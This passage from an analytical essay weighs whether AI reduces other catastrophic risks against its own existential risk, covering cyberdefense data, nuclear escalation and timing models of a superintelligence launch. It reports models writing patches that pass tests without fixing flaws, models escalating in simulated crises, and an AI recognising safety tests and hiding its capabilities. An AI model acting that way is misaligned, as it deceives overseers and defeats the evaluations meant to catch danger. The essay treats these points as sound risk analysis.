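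That pace is fairly typical of the flaws that attackers do use. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). If the owners of a program update half of the remaining unpatched machines every 30 days, 85% of the machines are still open to attack a week after the fix comes out. If automatic updates reach half of the remaining machines every two days, only 9% are. Faster updates could therefore help defenders as much as better searches for flaws.

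### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the most visible attempt to use AI for cyberdefense. Since April 2026, it has given selected companies and open-source programmers access to a powerful model, Mythos, to look for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, reports what it finds to the maintainers, who are often volunteers, and publishes a running count of this work (Anthropic, 2026).

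| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

(The stages don't nest neatly, because Anthropic sent some reports straight to maintainers without an outside check.)

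About 12% of the reported flaws therefore have a fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a much lower share from VulnCheck, which counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 that maintainers had received but not fixed. The figures differ because VulnCheck counted only the entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic also includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic's figure seems better for judging protection, since a fix works whether or not the maintainer replies. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ended its review with an advertisement for its own products.

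VulnCheck's main complaint still holds after this correction. Between early September and early November, Anthropic's models flagged nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. Volunteers who review reports like these have less time to fix serious flaws.

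Repairs seem to go better where a company pays people to make them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks in early 2026. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic also reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The public ledger leaves out repairs that partners make to their own products, so it understates what Glasswing has achieved, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

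AI can write the fixes too, but for now skilled programmers, who are in short supply, still have to check them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two frontier models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to fix six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a fix as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Few fixes succeeded. The models often blocked one line of attack and left others open, or wrote code that passed the tests without dealing with the cause. The study didn't cover simple flaws, and newer models may well do better.

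In the longer run, defenders may gain the advantage. The Talos researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the existing code, because fixed flaws rarely return. Cybersecurity is the most favourable setting for LeCun's contest between attack and defence, since the two sides meet repeatedly and a single loss is rarely fatal. But the defenders' advantage depends on programmers, and the models that now write much of their code, adding new flaws more slowly than old ones are fixed.

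Almost all of this concerns ordinary crime and spying. No cyberattack has yet killed many people, so we can't judge from past attacks whether AI has changed the chance of one that would, such as an attack that shut down a national power grid for weeks.

### When repair takes years

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, is harder to repair than ordinary software. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model found about lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. One result was a new attack, and the others supported the security of some lattice systems. A panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack doesn't break the new American standards, but the panel expected the attack to improve.

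Anthropic and OpenAI have also told the US government about weaknesses they haven't published. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to these findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

It is better for a cautious company to find such a weakness before a criminal or hostile government does. But replacing a method of encryption means updating banks, phones, satellites and government systems one by one, which can take a decade. New encryption also doesn't protect messages that spies have already copied. And if one company's model can find the weakness, another's may find it too, possibly long before the repairs are complete.

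### Nuclear war

AI could plausibly make nuclear war more or less likely, and there is very little evidence either way. It could help analysts tell a real missile launch from a false alarm, or check satellite pictures for breaches of an arms treaty. It could also help leaders see more clearly what the other side is doing during a crisis.

The same skills could make nuclear war more likely. Countries keep some of their nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile launchers so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a surprise attack. If AI made these weapons easy to track, an enemy might think a surprise attack could work, and their owner would have a reason to fire early in a crisis. Faster analysis might also leave less time to question a warning, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

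Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe a more indirect route. They borrow the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that governments that believe they are in an AI race may cooperate less, neglect safety and invest in autonomous weapons, all of which could make armed conflict more likely. They also think AI could do a great deal to help people deal with existential risks, but they don't estimate how strong any of these possible causes is or try to work out whether the harmful or helpful effect is larger.

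In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of countries in invented crises. All five showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to keep models like those away from the decision to launch, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Their agreement guards against a danger that AI created, so it can't count as protection that AI provides. The models in the experiment are now old, and the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if human leaders used a good model for advice.

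The historical record can't show whether AI makes nuclear war less likely. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since then, the world would have had a 44% chance of avoiding one for those 81 years. At 0.5% a year, it would have had a 67% chance. The record fits both rates reasonably well, so even if AI had halved the risk last year, the data wouldn't show it. Researchers could study smaller questions, such as how often analysts with and without AI mistake a harmless rocket for an attack. That would at least test the first step of the argument that AI reduces the risk.

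### Climate change and asteroids

Projections do exist for climate change. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that wide use of existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, or roughly 5% of emissions from energy. It expected electricity for data centres to cause 300 to 500 million tonnes of emissions that year. On those figures, AI would lower emissions overall.

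The estimated savings are less certain than the estimate for data centres. Companies are already building the data centres, but the savings depend on thousands of factories and building owners adopting the technology, and the agency warned that nothing currently ensures they will. People may also use more energy when AI makes it cheaper to use. And much of the saving would come from specialised control software, so it is weak evidence for or against releasing a frontier model.

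AI has already improved weather forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025, and found the AI model better on many measures, including predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones. Better forecasts can save lives in a storm, though they don't slow global warming.

Asteroids are the simplest case because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. Software can search old telescope pictures for asteroids that people missed, and an earlier warning gives engineers more time to deflect one. NASA showed in 2022 that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's orbit by crashing into it, without using a frontier model. But there is little risk to remove, since Ord put the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. For AI that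 doesn't share human aims, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give Ord's estimate as one in ten. Even if AI eliminated the asteroid danger, that would offset only a hundred-thousandth of the risk that Ord thinks AI brings.

The last column of the table gives the confidence that the evidence supports about the direction of AI's effect.

| Hazard | Direction of AI's effect | Best evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
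| Human-caused epidemics | More likely | Expert forecasts of a rise from 0.3% to 1.5% a year; a trial with mid-2025 models found no clear help for novices | Moderate, but low for the size |
| Natural pandemics | Fewer deaths; no sign of fewer outbreaks | The randomised trial of baricitinib | Moderate for a small effect |
| Cyberattacks in 2026 | Probably worse | Additions to CISA's list up by 37% to 45%; most of the flaws that Anthropic reported still have no fix | Moderate |
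| Cyberattacks in the long run | Possibly better | Firefox repairs; the limited stock of old code | Low |
| Nuclear war | Unknown | Arguments about causes, and simulated crises with old models | Very low |
| Climate change | Possibly lower emissions | The International Energy Agency's projection for 2035 | Low |
| Asteroids | Slightly safer | Software that finds asteroids in telescope pictures | High, and the effect is tiny |

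## How much would AI have to lower other risks to offset its own?

Even if AI protects people from pandemics, war and other catastrophes, that protection might not justify the danger AI itself brings. Whether it does depends on how large the other dangers would be without AI, and on whether AI would become safer if people waited.

### Background risk and transition risk

A weak artery could burst in any year that a patient lives with it. An operation would fix it, but the patient might die during surgery. The artery poses a background risk, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. The operation poses a transition risk, which people take once, when they move from one situation to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling the two "state risk" and "step risk", and Ord uses it in *The Precipice* (2020).

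Asteroids are a typical background risk. As *State vs. step risk* points out, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, so there is some reason to deal with the danger early. AI is perhaps the clearest transition risk. On this view, the danger is greatest when people first build a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than the best humans in nearly every field. Failure at that point means an existential catastrophe, but if the transition goes well, the superintelligence can protect people from the other hazards.

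Most of the calculations below are about superintelligence, so they apply only indirectly to today's frontier models. Releasing a frontier model might bring superintelligence closer, or might provide a little of the same protection against other risks.

Small background risks add up over time. If the chance of a catastrophe is λ per year, the chance of avoiding one for t years is e^(−λt). At 0.1% a year, the risk over a century is about 9.5%.

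### AI can't remove more risk than there is

AI can't remove more risk than the other hazards pose in total. Ord's estimates give some idea of that total. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists them by hazard.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
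| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 |

On Ord's figures, the risks other than AI total about 8.7% over the century if the risks are independent. Even if AI removed all of them on the first day of the century, the world would have exchanged an 8.7% risk for a 10% risk from AI. If AI removed half of the other risk, that would offset an AI risk of only about 4.5%.

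These are one philosopher's judgements, and they are too rough for the difference between 8.7% and 10% to matter. Ord's figure for AI also assumes that people work hard to make AI safe. McAleese cites two surveys of experts. In one, the average estimate of the chance that human-level AI causes an existential catastrophe was 18%. In the other, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. With a 5% risk of its own, AI would lower total risk if it removed a little over half of the other risk.

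About three-fifths of the 8.7% comes from the rows for unforeseen and other dangers, and it's hard to say how AI would protect against a danger nobody has identified. Nearly all the rest comes from engineered pandemics. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and all the natural hazards contribute only about 0.32 percentage points in total. If AI eliminated all of those smaller risks but made an engineered pandemic a tenth more likely, the total risk would rise slightly.

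That makes it harder to argue that AI will offset its own risk, because engineered pandemics are the hazard for which the evidence of harm from AI is strongest. Ord's 1 in 30 may also already include attackers who get help from AI, in which case part of it should be counted as AI risk instead. If a third of it comes from AI's help, the ceiling would drop from 8.7% to about 7.7%, and AI's own risk would rise by about a percentage point.

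The ceiling could also be higher than Ord thinks. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect roughly 10²² stars but have seen no sign of alien civilisations, so something must usually prevent life from spreading across space. If that obstacle is still ahead of us, it is probably some danger other than a superintelligence that takes over and expands, because we would see the results of that too. This other danger might come before superintelligence does.

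This is a reason to take unknown dangers seriously, but we can't use it to estimate how large they are. The hard step may be behind us, for instance if life almost never starts. An AI could also destroy its creators without leaving their planet.

### What is a year worth?

Open Philanthropy, an American funder of scientific research and work on catastrophic risks, tried to quantify the value of getting AI sooner. Its 2015 post *Differential Technological Development* is named after Bostrom's term for speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

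The figures come from a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, of which 5 percentage points came from AI, leaving 14 for everything else. Open Philanthropy assumed that those 14 points were spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, and that safely developed advanced AI would make the remaining risk negligible. It counted only extinction by 2100.

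Getting AI one year sooner then removes 14 / 85, or about 0.16 percentage points, of risk. Hurrying would cancel that gain if it raised AI's own risk from 5% to 5.16%, a relative increase of only 3.3%. Getting AI ten years sooner removes about 1.65 percentage points, which a 33% relative increase in AI's risk would cancel.

The model doesn't include an estimate of how much hurrying would raise AI's risk. In Open Philanthropy's example, 20 more years of safety research would cut the risk from 5% to 2.5%. Losing one of those years adds 0.125 points on average, which is less than 0.16 points, so a faster arrival makes extinction less likely. If the same research took only 15 years, each lost year would add about 0.167 points, and a faster arrival would make extinction slightly more likely. Nobody knows to within five years how long the research would take, so Open Philanthropy was right to conclude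 that the overall effect "seems unclear".

With Ord's numbers, speeding up clearly raises total risk in the same example. The other risks are about 0.087 percentage points a year. If 20 years of research would halve AI's risk from 10% to 5%, each lost year of research adds 0.25 points, nearly three times the risk it avoids. The result depends on the ratio of AI's risk to all the others combined. Open Philanthropy calculated that the benefit of a one-year speed-up is canceled if it raises AI's risk by about 12% when that risk is a tenth as large as the rest, or by just 0.12% when it is ten times as large.

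Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the survey, whose participants were probably more worried about extinction than most people. It listed many other weaknesses. For example, AI might not end the danger from nuclear weapons, and the speed of progress could affect which country gets advanced AI first.

The assumption that risk is spread evenly over time may be the most misleading. Suppose a dangerous new technology would arrive in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050. Bringing AI forward to 2045 gives no extra protection against that technology, because AI would have arrived before it anyway. Earlier AI removes only the risk people would have faced between the new arrival date and the old one. If the other dangers are small now and will grow later, skipping a year soon removes less than the average annual risk.

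### When should people stop waiting?

The patient with the weak artery could also wait for surgeons to improve. Waiting too long is dangerous, but so is operating while the technique is still crude. A simple formula gives the best time to operate.

Let λ be the background risk per year, and let q be the chance that launching a superintelligence now ends in an existential catastrophe. Assume that a successful launch ends the background risk for good, and that safety research reduces q at a steady rate κ, so that q falls by about 10% a year if κ is 10%. The chance of surviving for t years and then surviving the launch is:

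P = e^(−λt) × (1 − q)

Waiting a little longer reduces the launch risk at a rate of κ × q per year. It also gives some other catastrophe a chance to destroy a world that would have come through the launch, which costs λ × (1 − q) per year. People should wait while the gain is larger than the cost. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, which happens when:

q = λ / (λ + κ)

The table shows what this means if the launch risk starts at 50%.

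| Background risk per year (λ) | Rate at which launch risk falls (κ) | Launch when the risk reaches | Years of waiting | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 39 | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 17 | 77% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 170 | 77% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.3% | 17 | 98% |

Ord's estimates for everything except AI imply a background risk of about 0.09% a year. If safety research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, people should launch when that risk falls to about 0.9%, roughly a tenth of the 8.7% ceiling. The ceiling is the right limit if the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and going without it for a century. If people can also launch later, a 5% risk no longer looks reasonable, because a couple of decades of research would remove most of it while adding only about two percentage points of background risk.

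Under the formula, launching early also makes sense if safety research is going badly. When κ is small, waiting does little to lower the launch risk, and if κ is zero, it is best to launch immediately at any risk short of certain disaster. This follows from assuming that the background risk never falls. A constant risk, however small, eventually destroys everyone, so a launch that might end it is better than never launching. But governments can reduce the background risk in other ways, such as better vaccines and arms control, which make waiting safer and lower the launch risk that people should accept.

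Different people may also put different numbers into the formula. A government that fears its own destruction in a nuclear war might use a background risk of 1% a year, even though the risk to humanity is only 0.1%. It would launch once the launch risk fell to 9%, when everyone else would want it to wait for 1%. Suppose researchers publish a method that cuts the launch risk from 20% to 5%. The method makes things worse if it leads the government to launch now when it would otherwise have waited until the risk was down to 1%. If the government would have launched at 20% anyway, the method prevents most of the danger.

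### What if the protection is only partial?

The formula assumes that a successful launch removes all the background risk, which is very generous. Suppose it removes only a share s, so that a risk of (1 − s) × λ per year remains afterwards. Over a fixed period of T years, the chance of survival is now:

P = e^(−λt) × (1 − q) × e^(−(1 − s)λ(T − t))

A year of waiting now costs only the part of the background risk that AI would have removed, so sλ takes the place of λ and the best time to launch is when:

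q = sλ / (sλ + κ)

If the background risk is 0.1% and κ is 10%, an AI that removes half of the background risk should not be launched until its launch risk falls to about 0.5%. If it removes a tenth, the limit is 0.1%.

The share of background risk that AI removes depends on which hazards it protects people from. On Ord's figures, an AI that ended all danger from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural hazards would remove only about 3.5% of that risk, so its launch should wait until the launch risk is about 1 in 3,000. An AI that reliably prevented engineered pandemics and did nothing else would remove 37%, which puts the limit on launch risk at about 1 in 300.

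If AI raises the background risk, s is negative. Each year of delay then reduces the launch risk and postpones the extra danger, so this argument for launching early fails. Judging by the experts' forecasts of human-caused epidemics, AI may well be raising the risk of engineered pandemics now. A better future system could reverse this, but its makers would have to show that it did.

### The case for delay

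McAleese reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. He compares that yearly reduction with the risk people run by waiting.

The background risks in his comparison are natural hazards, nuclear war and environmental damage. On Ord's figures they add up to about 0.003 points a year, so a year of delay removes around 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese concludes that if these were the only other dangers, people could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without much background risk building up. (It would come to about three points, which is small next to 50.)

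The comparison is closer once McAleese includes other dangerous technologies, such as engineered viruses and microscopic self-replicating machines. He treats these as transition risks, and by Ord's estimates they total about 8% for the century, nearly as much as AI. McAleese finds the strongest argument for speed in these risks. If superintelligence comes first, people have its help with the other transitions, whereas if it comes last, they face all of them without help. But rushing to build it first leaves less time for safety research, which could cancel the benefit. He prefers to slow the other dangerous technologies as well, though he admits that the international coordination this requires may be hard to achieve.

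Engineered pandemics don't fit neatly among the transition risks, though, because once many people can make a dangerous virus, somebody might release one in any year. Counting them and everything else on Ord's list except AI as background risk raises the risk from waiting to about 0.09 percentage points a year. Safety progress that lowers AI risk by a full point would still reduce risk by eleven times as much as a year of waiting adds.

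McAleese's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the risk falls by one percentage point a year, which he calls very uncertain. He expects roughly steady progress because a growing number of researchers would make up for the problems getting harder. But going from 2% to 1% halves the remaining risk, and could take far longer than going from 50% to 49%. If progress is steady, people should wait about 50 years, until the problem is nearly solved. If the risk instead falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the formula above shows that a year's research removes less risk than the background risk for that year once the launch risk drops below about 0.9%. In both cases, launching at a risk of 10% or 20% would be much too early.

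Delay has side effects that neither calculation includes. Computer chips would keep getting cheaper, so more groups could afford to build a superintelligence, including some without safety teams. A war between great powers could break out during the delay and make cooperation on safety much harder. Both calculations also assume that everyone waits, and the world doesn't get an extra year if one company waits while its rivals continue.

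### Is standing still safe?

Economists have studied a related question, which is how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises living standards by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. He values a year of life in the United States at about six times what a person consumes in a year ($250,000 against $40,000). People should keep using the AI as long as:

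risk per year × value of a year of life ≤ growth per year

With these numbers, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ.

If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds as much to well-being as the last. The value of life then rises so slowly that people should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. If γ is 2, the benefit of extra consumption falls much faster, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the AI's risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all for either value of γ.

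Jones also considers a single gamble, in which people run the whole risk at once and then enjoy 10% growth instead of 2%. With γ at 2, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite wealth would raise that only to 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much better off money can make anyone. The largest acceptable risk is 29% if AI also halves the ordinary death rate, but that is a separate argument. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds very little tolerance for extinction risk when γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

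Jones's model assumes that a world without AI has no risk of extinction, so AI can't reduce that risk. A background risk is easy to add because the model treats a 1% chance of extinction like a 1% chance of any other death. If the world without AI has a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and AI removes it, the largest acceptable extinction risk from AI rises from 4.9% to about 9.6%. Protection against even a small background risk can therefore be worth as much as a huge increase in growth. But this calculation again compares using AI now with never using it, and Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the AI is safer.

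Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the opposite assumption, that standing still is dangerous. In their main model, the yearly risk depends on the world's level of technology, so if technology stopped advancing today, people would live with today's risk every year until a catastrophe happened. Returning to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long, because people would then have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

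If the world will eventually become safe, faster progress means spending less time at each dangerous stage on the way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty. Risk could therefore rise for a while and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich. This pattern requires γ to be above 1, the same property that makes people in Jones's model reluctant to gamble on growth.

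Speed has a modest effect in their worked example. They set today's risk at 0.1% a year and give civilisation about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and a launch risk of just over 1% would cancel the gain.

The effect of speed is less certain when the danger comes from inventing new technologies rather than having them. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time it lasts, so the total risk stays the same. If the power is 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total doubles. If the power is below 1, going faster lowers the total. The power is probably above 1 for rushed AI development, because safety researchers get less time to study each model before the next one arrives.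 Good policy can offset some of the added risk, especially when one safety measure covers many experiments, as testing sewage for new viruses does.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that earlier work mostly assumed that stagnation was perfectly safe. They find that if any risky technology already exists, the speed of progress that minimises total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high. This is a fair criticism of models like Jones's, but it doesn't settle what to do about AI, because their result is about speeding up all technology together.

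In one example from their 2024 paper, technology keeps getting more dangerous, while safety measures improve at a rate that nobody can speed up. If technology advances slowly enough, the total risk is limited and civilisation may survive. If it advances faster, the danger grows too quickly for the safety measures to contain, and catastrophe becomes certain. Speeding up AI alone could have this effect if research on controlling it, and the laws and institutions that govern it, can't keep pace.

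## Should ordinary deaths count among the risks that AI could replace?

The calculations so far have mostly weighed AI's danger against pandemics, wars and other catastrophes. But about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age, and at that pace nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century. If a superintelligence could cure ageing, it would remove far more risk for people now alive than eliminating every other risk on Ord's list would.

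Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that ordinary deaths should count. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of AI development, titled their book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. Other critics compare building it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for very little. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during the operation but will probably die within months without it.

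In the terms used earlier, ageing is a background risk and launching a superintelligence is a transition risk. A cure for ageing would be a protective effect rather than a replacement, because it would not lead anyone to give up a dangerous activity.

Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but the loss of all later generations adds nothing to the harm. An "impersonal" standpoint also counts those generations. Bostrom doesn't say that the person-affecting standpoint is the right one overall, and he leaves the impersonal analysis for future work.

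### The simple model

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately, rather than never, raises life expectancy if:

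(1 − chance of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life also gets better, so that each year after the launch is worth twice as much as a year now, Bostrom's limits rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

As before, though, people can also wait for safety research to lower the risk, so Bostrom's next model asks when to launch. Its solution amounts to waiting until the launch risk q has fallen to:

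q = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which research lowers the launch risk. The formula is almost the same as the earlier one for the best time to launch, but with ordinary deaths in place of existential catastrophes. If research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, people should launch when the risk falls to about 19%, whereas the earlier formula gave 0.9%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) had already warned that selfish people who value their own survival should take more risk than is best for humanity.

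| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when it reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves little when research is slow, and it doesn't need to last long when research is fast. The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and research moves at a moderate pace.

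This model overstates how many people would die during a delay. At its death rate of 2.5%, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but the actual figure is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the world's population. The model spreads deaths evenly over people's lives, but most people die old, so far fewer would die during a delay of a few years than it predicts. With the real death rate in the formula and 10% yearly progress, people should launch when the risk falls to about 6%, which is still much higher than the earlier formula allowed. If the risk started at 20%, they would wait about 11 years instead of eight months, which hardly suggests rushing.

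The best time to launch also depends heavily on people's values. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. In the basic model, it is best to launch at once. If people care 3% less about each further year into the future, the best wait is 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is again best to launch at once. If extra years are then worth less to people who already have many, the best wait is a little over four years. Bostrom rightly asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

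### A short pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study, and to slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In most of his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. Researchers would remove nearly half of the risk in the first 16 months. With these rates, the best pause before deployment is usually between a few months and a few years.

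If people can also choose how quickly to reach that point, hurrying is often the best choice in the model because the most productive safety research then starts sooner. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also adds safety tests to the model, and finds that launching when the tests go well and waiting when they go badly is better than fixing a date in advance. The tests he imagines are crude and usually couldn't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but the AI doesn't manipulate their results, as a real one might. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that a clever enough AI could recognise a test and hide what it can do. A dangerous system might then pass, and the pause would end too early.

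The advice to hurry depends on the burst of progress at the end, and Bostrom's rates for that burst are assumptions. If the finished system is too dangerous to study safely, or its makers deploy it immediately because a rival is close behind, people will have hurried through the earlier years of research without getting that burst.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might push the work into secret military projects, or come too early and discredit later warnings. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI leaps forward when the pause ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, but notes that the leaders are now only months apart. He says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

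### Would superintelligence deliver the cures?

Bostrom mostly assumes that AI would prevent ordinary deaths. He describes regrown neurons for Alzheimer's patients and cancer treatments without side effects, and says these become "realistic and imminent" with a superintelligence guiding the research. That is plausible for something much smarter than the best human scientists, but no existing treatment reverses human ageing, and nobody knows how hard it would be to develop one.

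The treatments would also need testing and manufacturing, which took far longer than design did for Moderna's Covid vaccine. Bostrom expects clinical trials to slow down medicine developed by AI that falls just short of superintelligence. But such a delay barely affects the simple model, which depends much more on how many people get the treatment and whether they could have had it anyway.

| Change to the simple model | Highest risk at which average life expectancy still rises |
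|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| The treatment arrives ten years after the launch | 96% |
| Only 1 in 10 survivors gets it | 77% |
| Only 1 in 100 survivors gets it | 25% |
| Ordinary research has a 50% chance of producing it in time | 49% |

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested that perhaps only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 1 in 80,000. That is an extreme case, and successful medicines usually get cheaper. But the paper's model averages over everyone, so a gamble can count as acceptable under it even when most people would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit.

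### Could slower or narrower research do the same?

The heart patient might have a third option, such as a new drug. For ageing, the third option would be ordinary medical research, perhaps helped by specialised AI. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough there could push the best launch date back considerably. Suppose people became confident that research would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

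Bostrom works through scenarios in which the death rate falls this way, but doesn't estimate how likely they are. One reader found this omission strange, given how closely the paper models safety progress. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it has been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to pause late rather than early.

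This is a large concession, because if AI short of superintelligence can speed up research on ageing, people should compare launching a superintelligence with using narrower AI for medicine while safety research continues. BenevolentAI's specialised software identified a useful Covid drug without putting anyone's life at risk. Ageing is far harder, and narrow tools may not get far with it. But unless they have almost no chance of succeeding, 97% is much too high a limit.

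### Do only existing people count?

Bostrom's choice of standpoint surprised people because he is known for the opposite one. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely, since so many people could live in the future. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says Bostrom greatly influenced his views on AI, calls the new paper's restriction to one moral view a "deniability clause". In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom can make a case for rushing and then say, when challenged, that he was only working out what that view implies.

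Bostrom did reply to his readers in roughly this way. He said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting standpoint all things considered, but that it might be one voice in a "moral parliament" of different views, so it was worth knowing what it recommends. That is a normal way to do philosophy, but the paper doesn't always keep to it. It concludes that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, without adding that this is true only if future people don't count.

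Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. This is true, but people can care less about future people and still care whether there are any. Most people would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if everyone alive could expect to live out a happy life.

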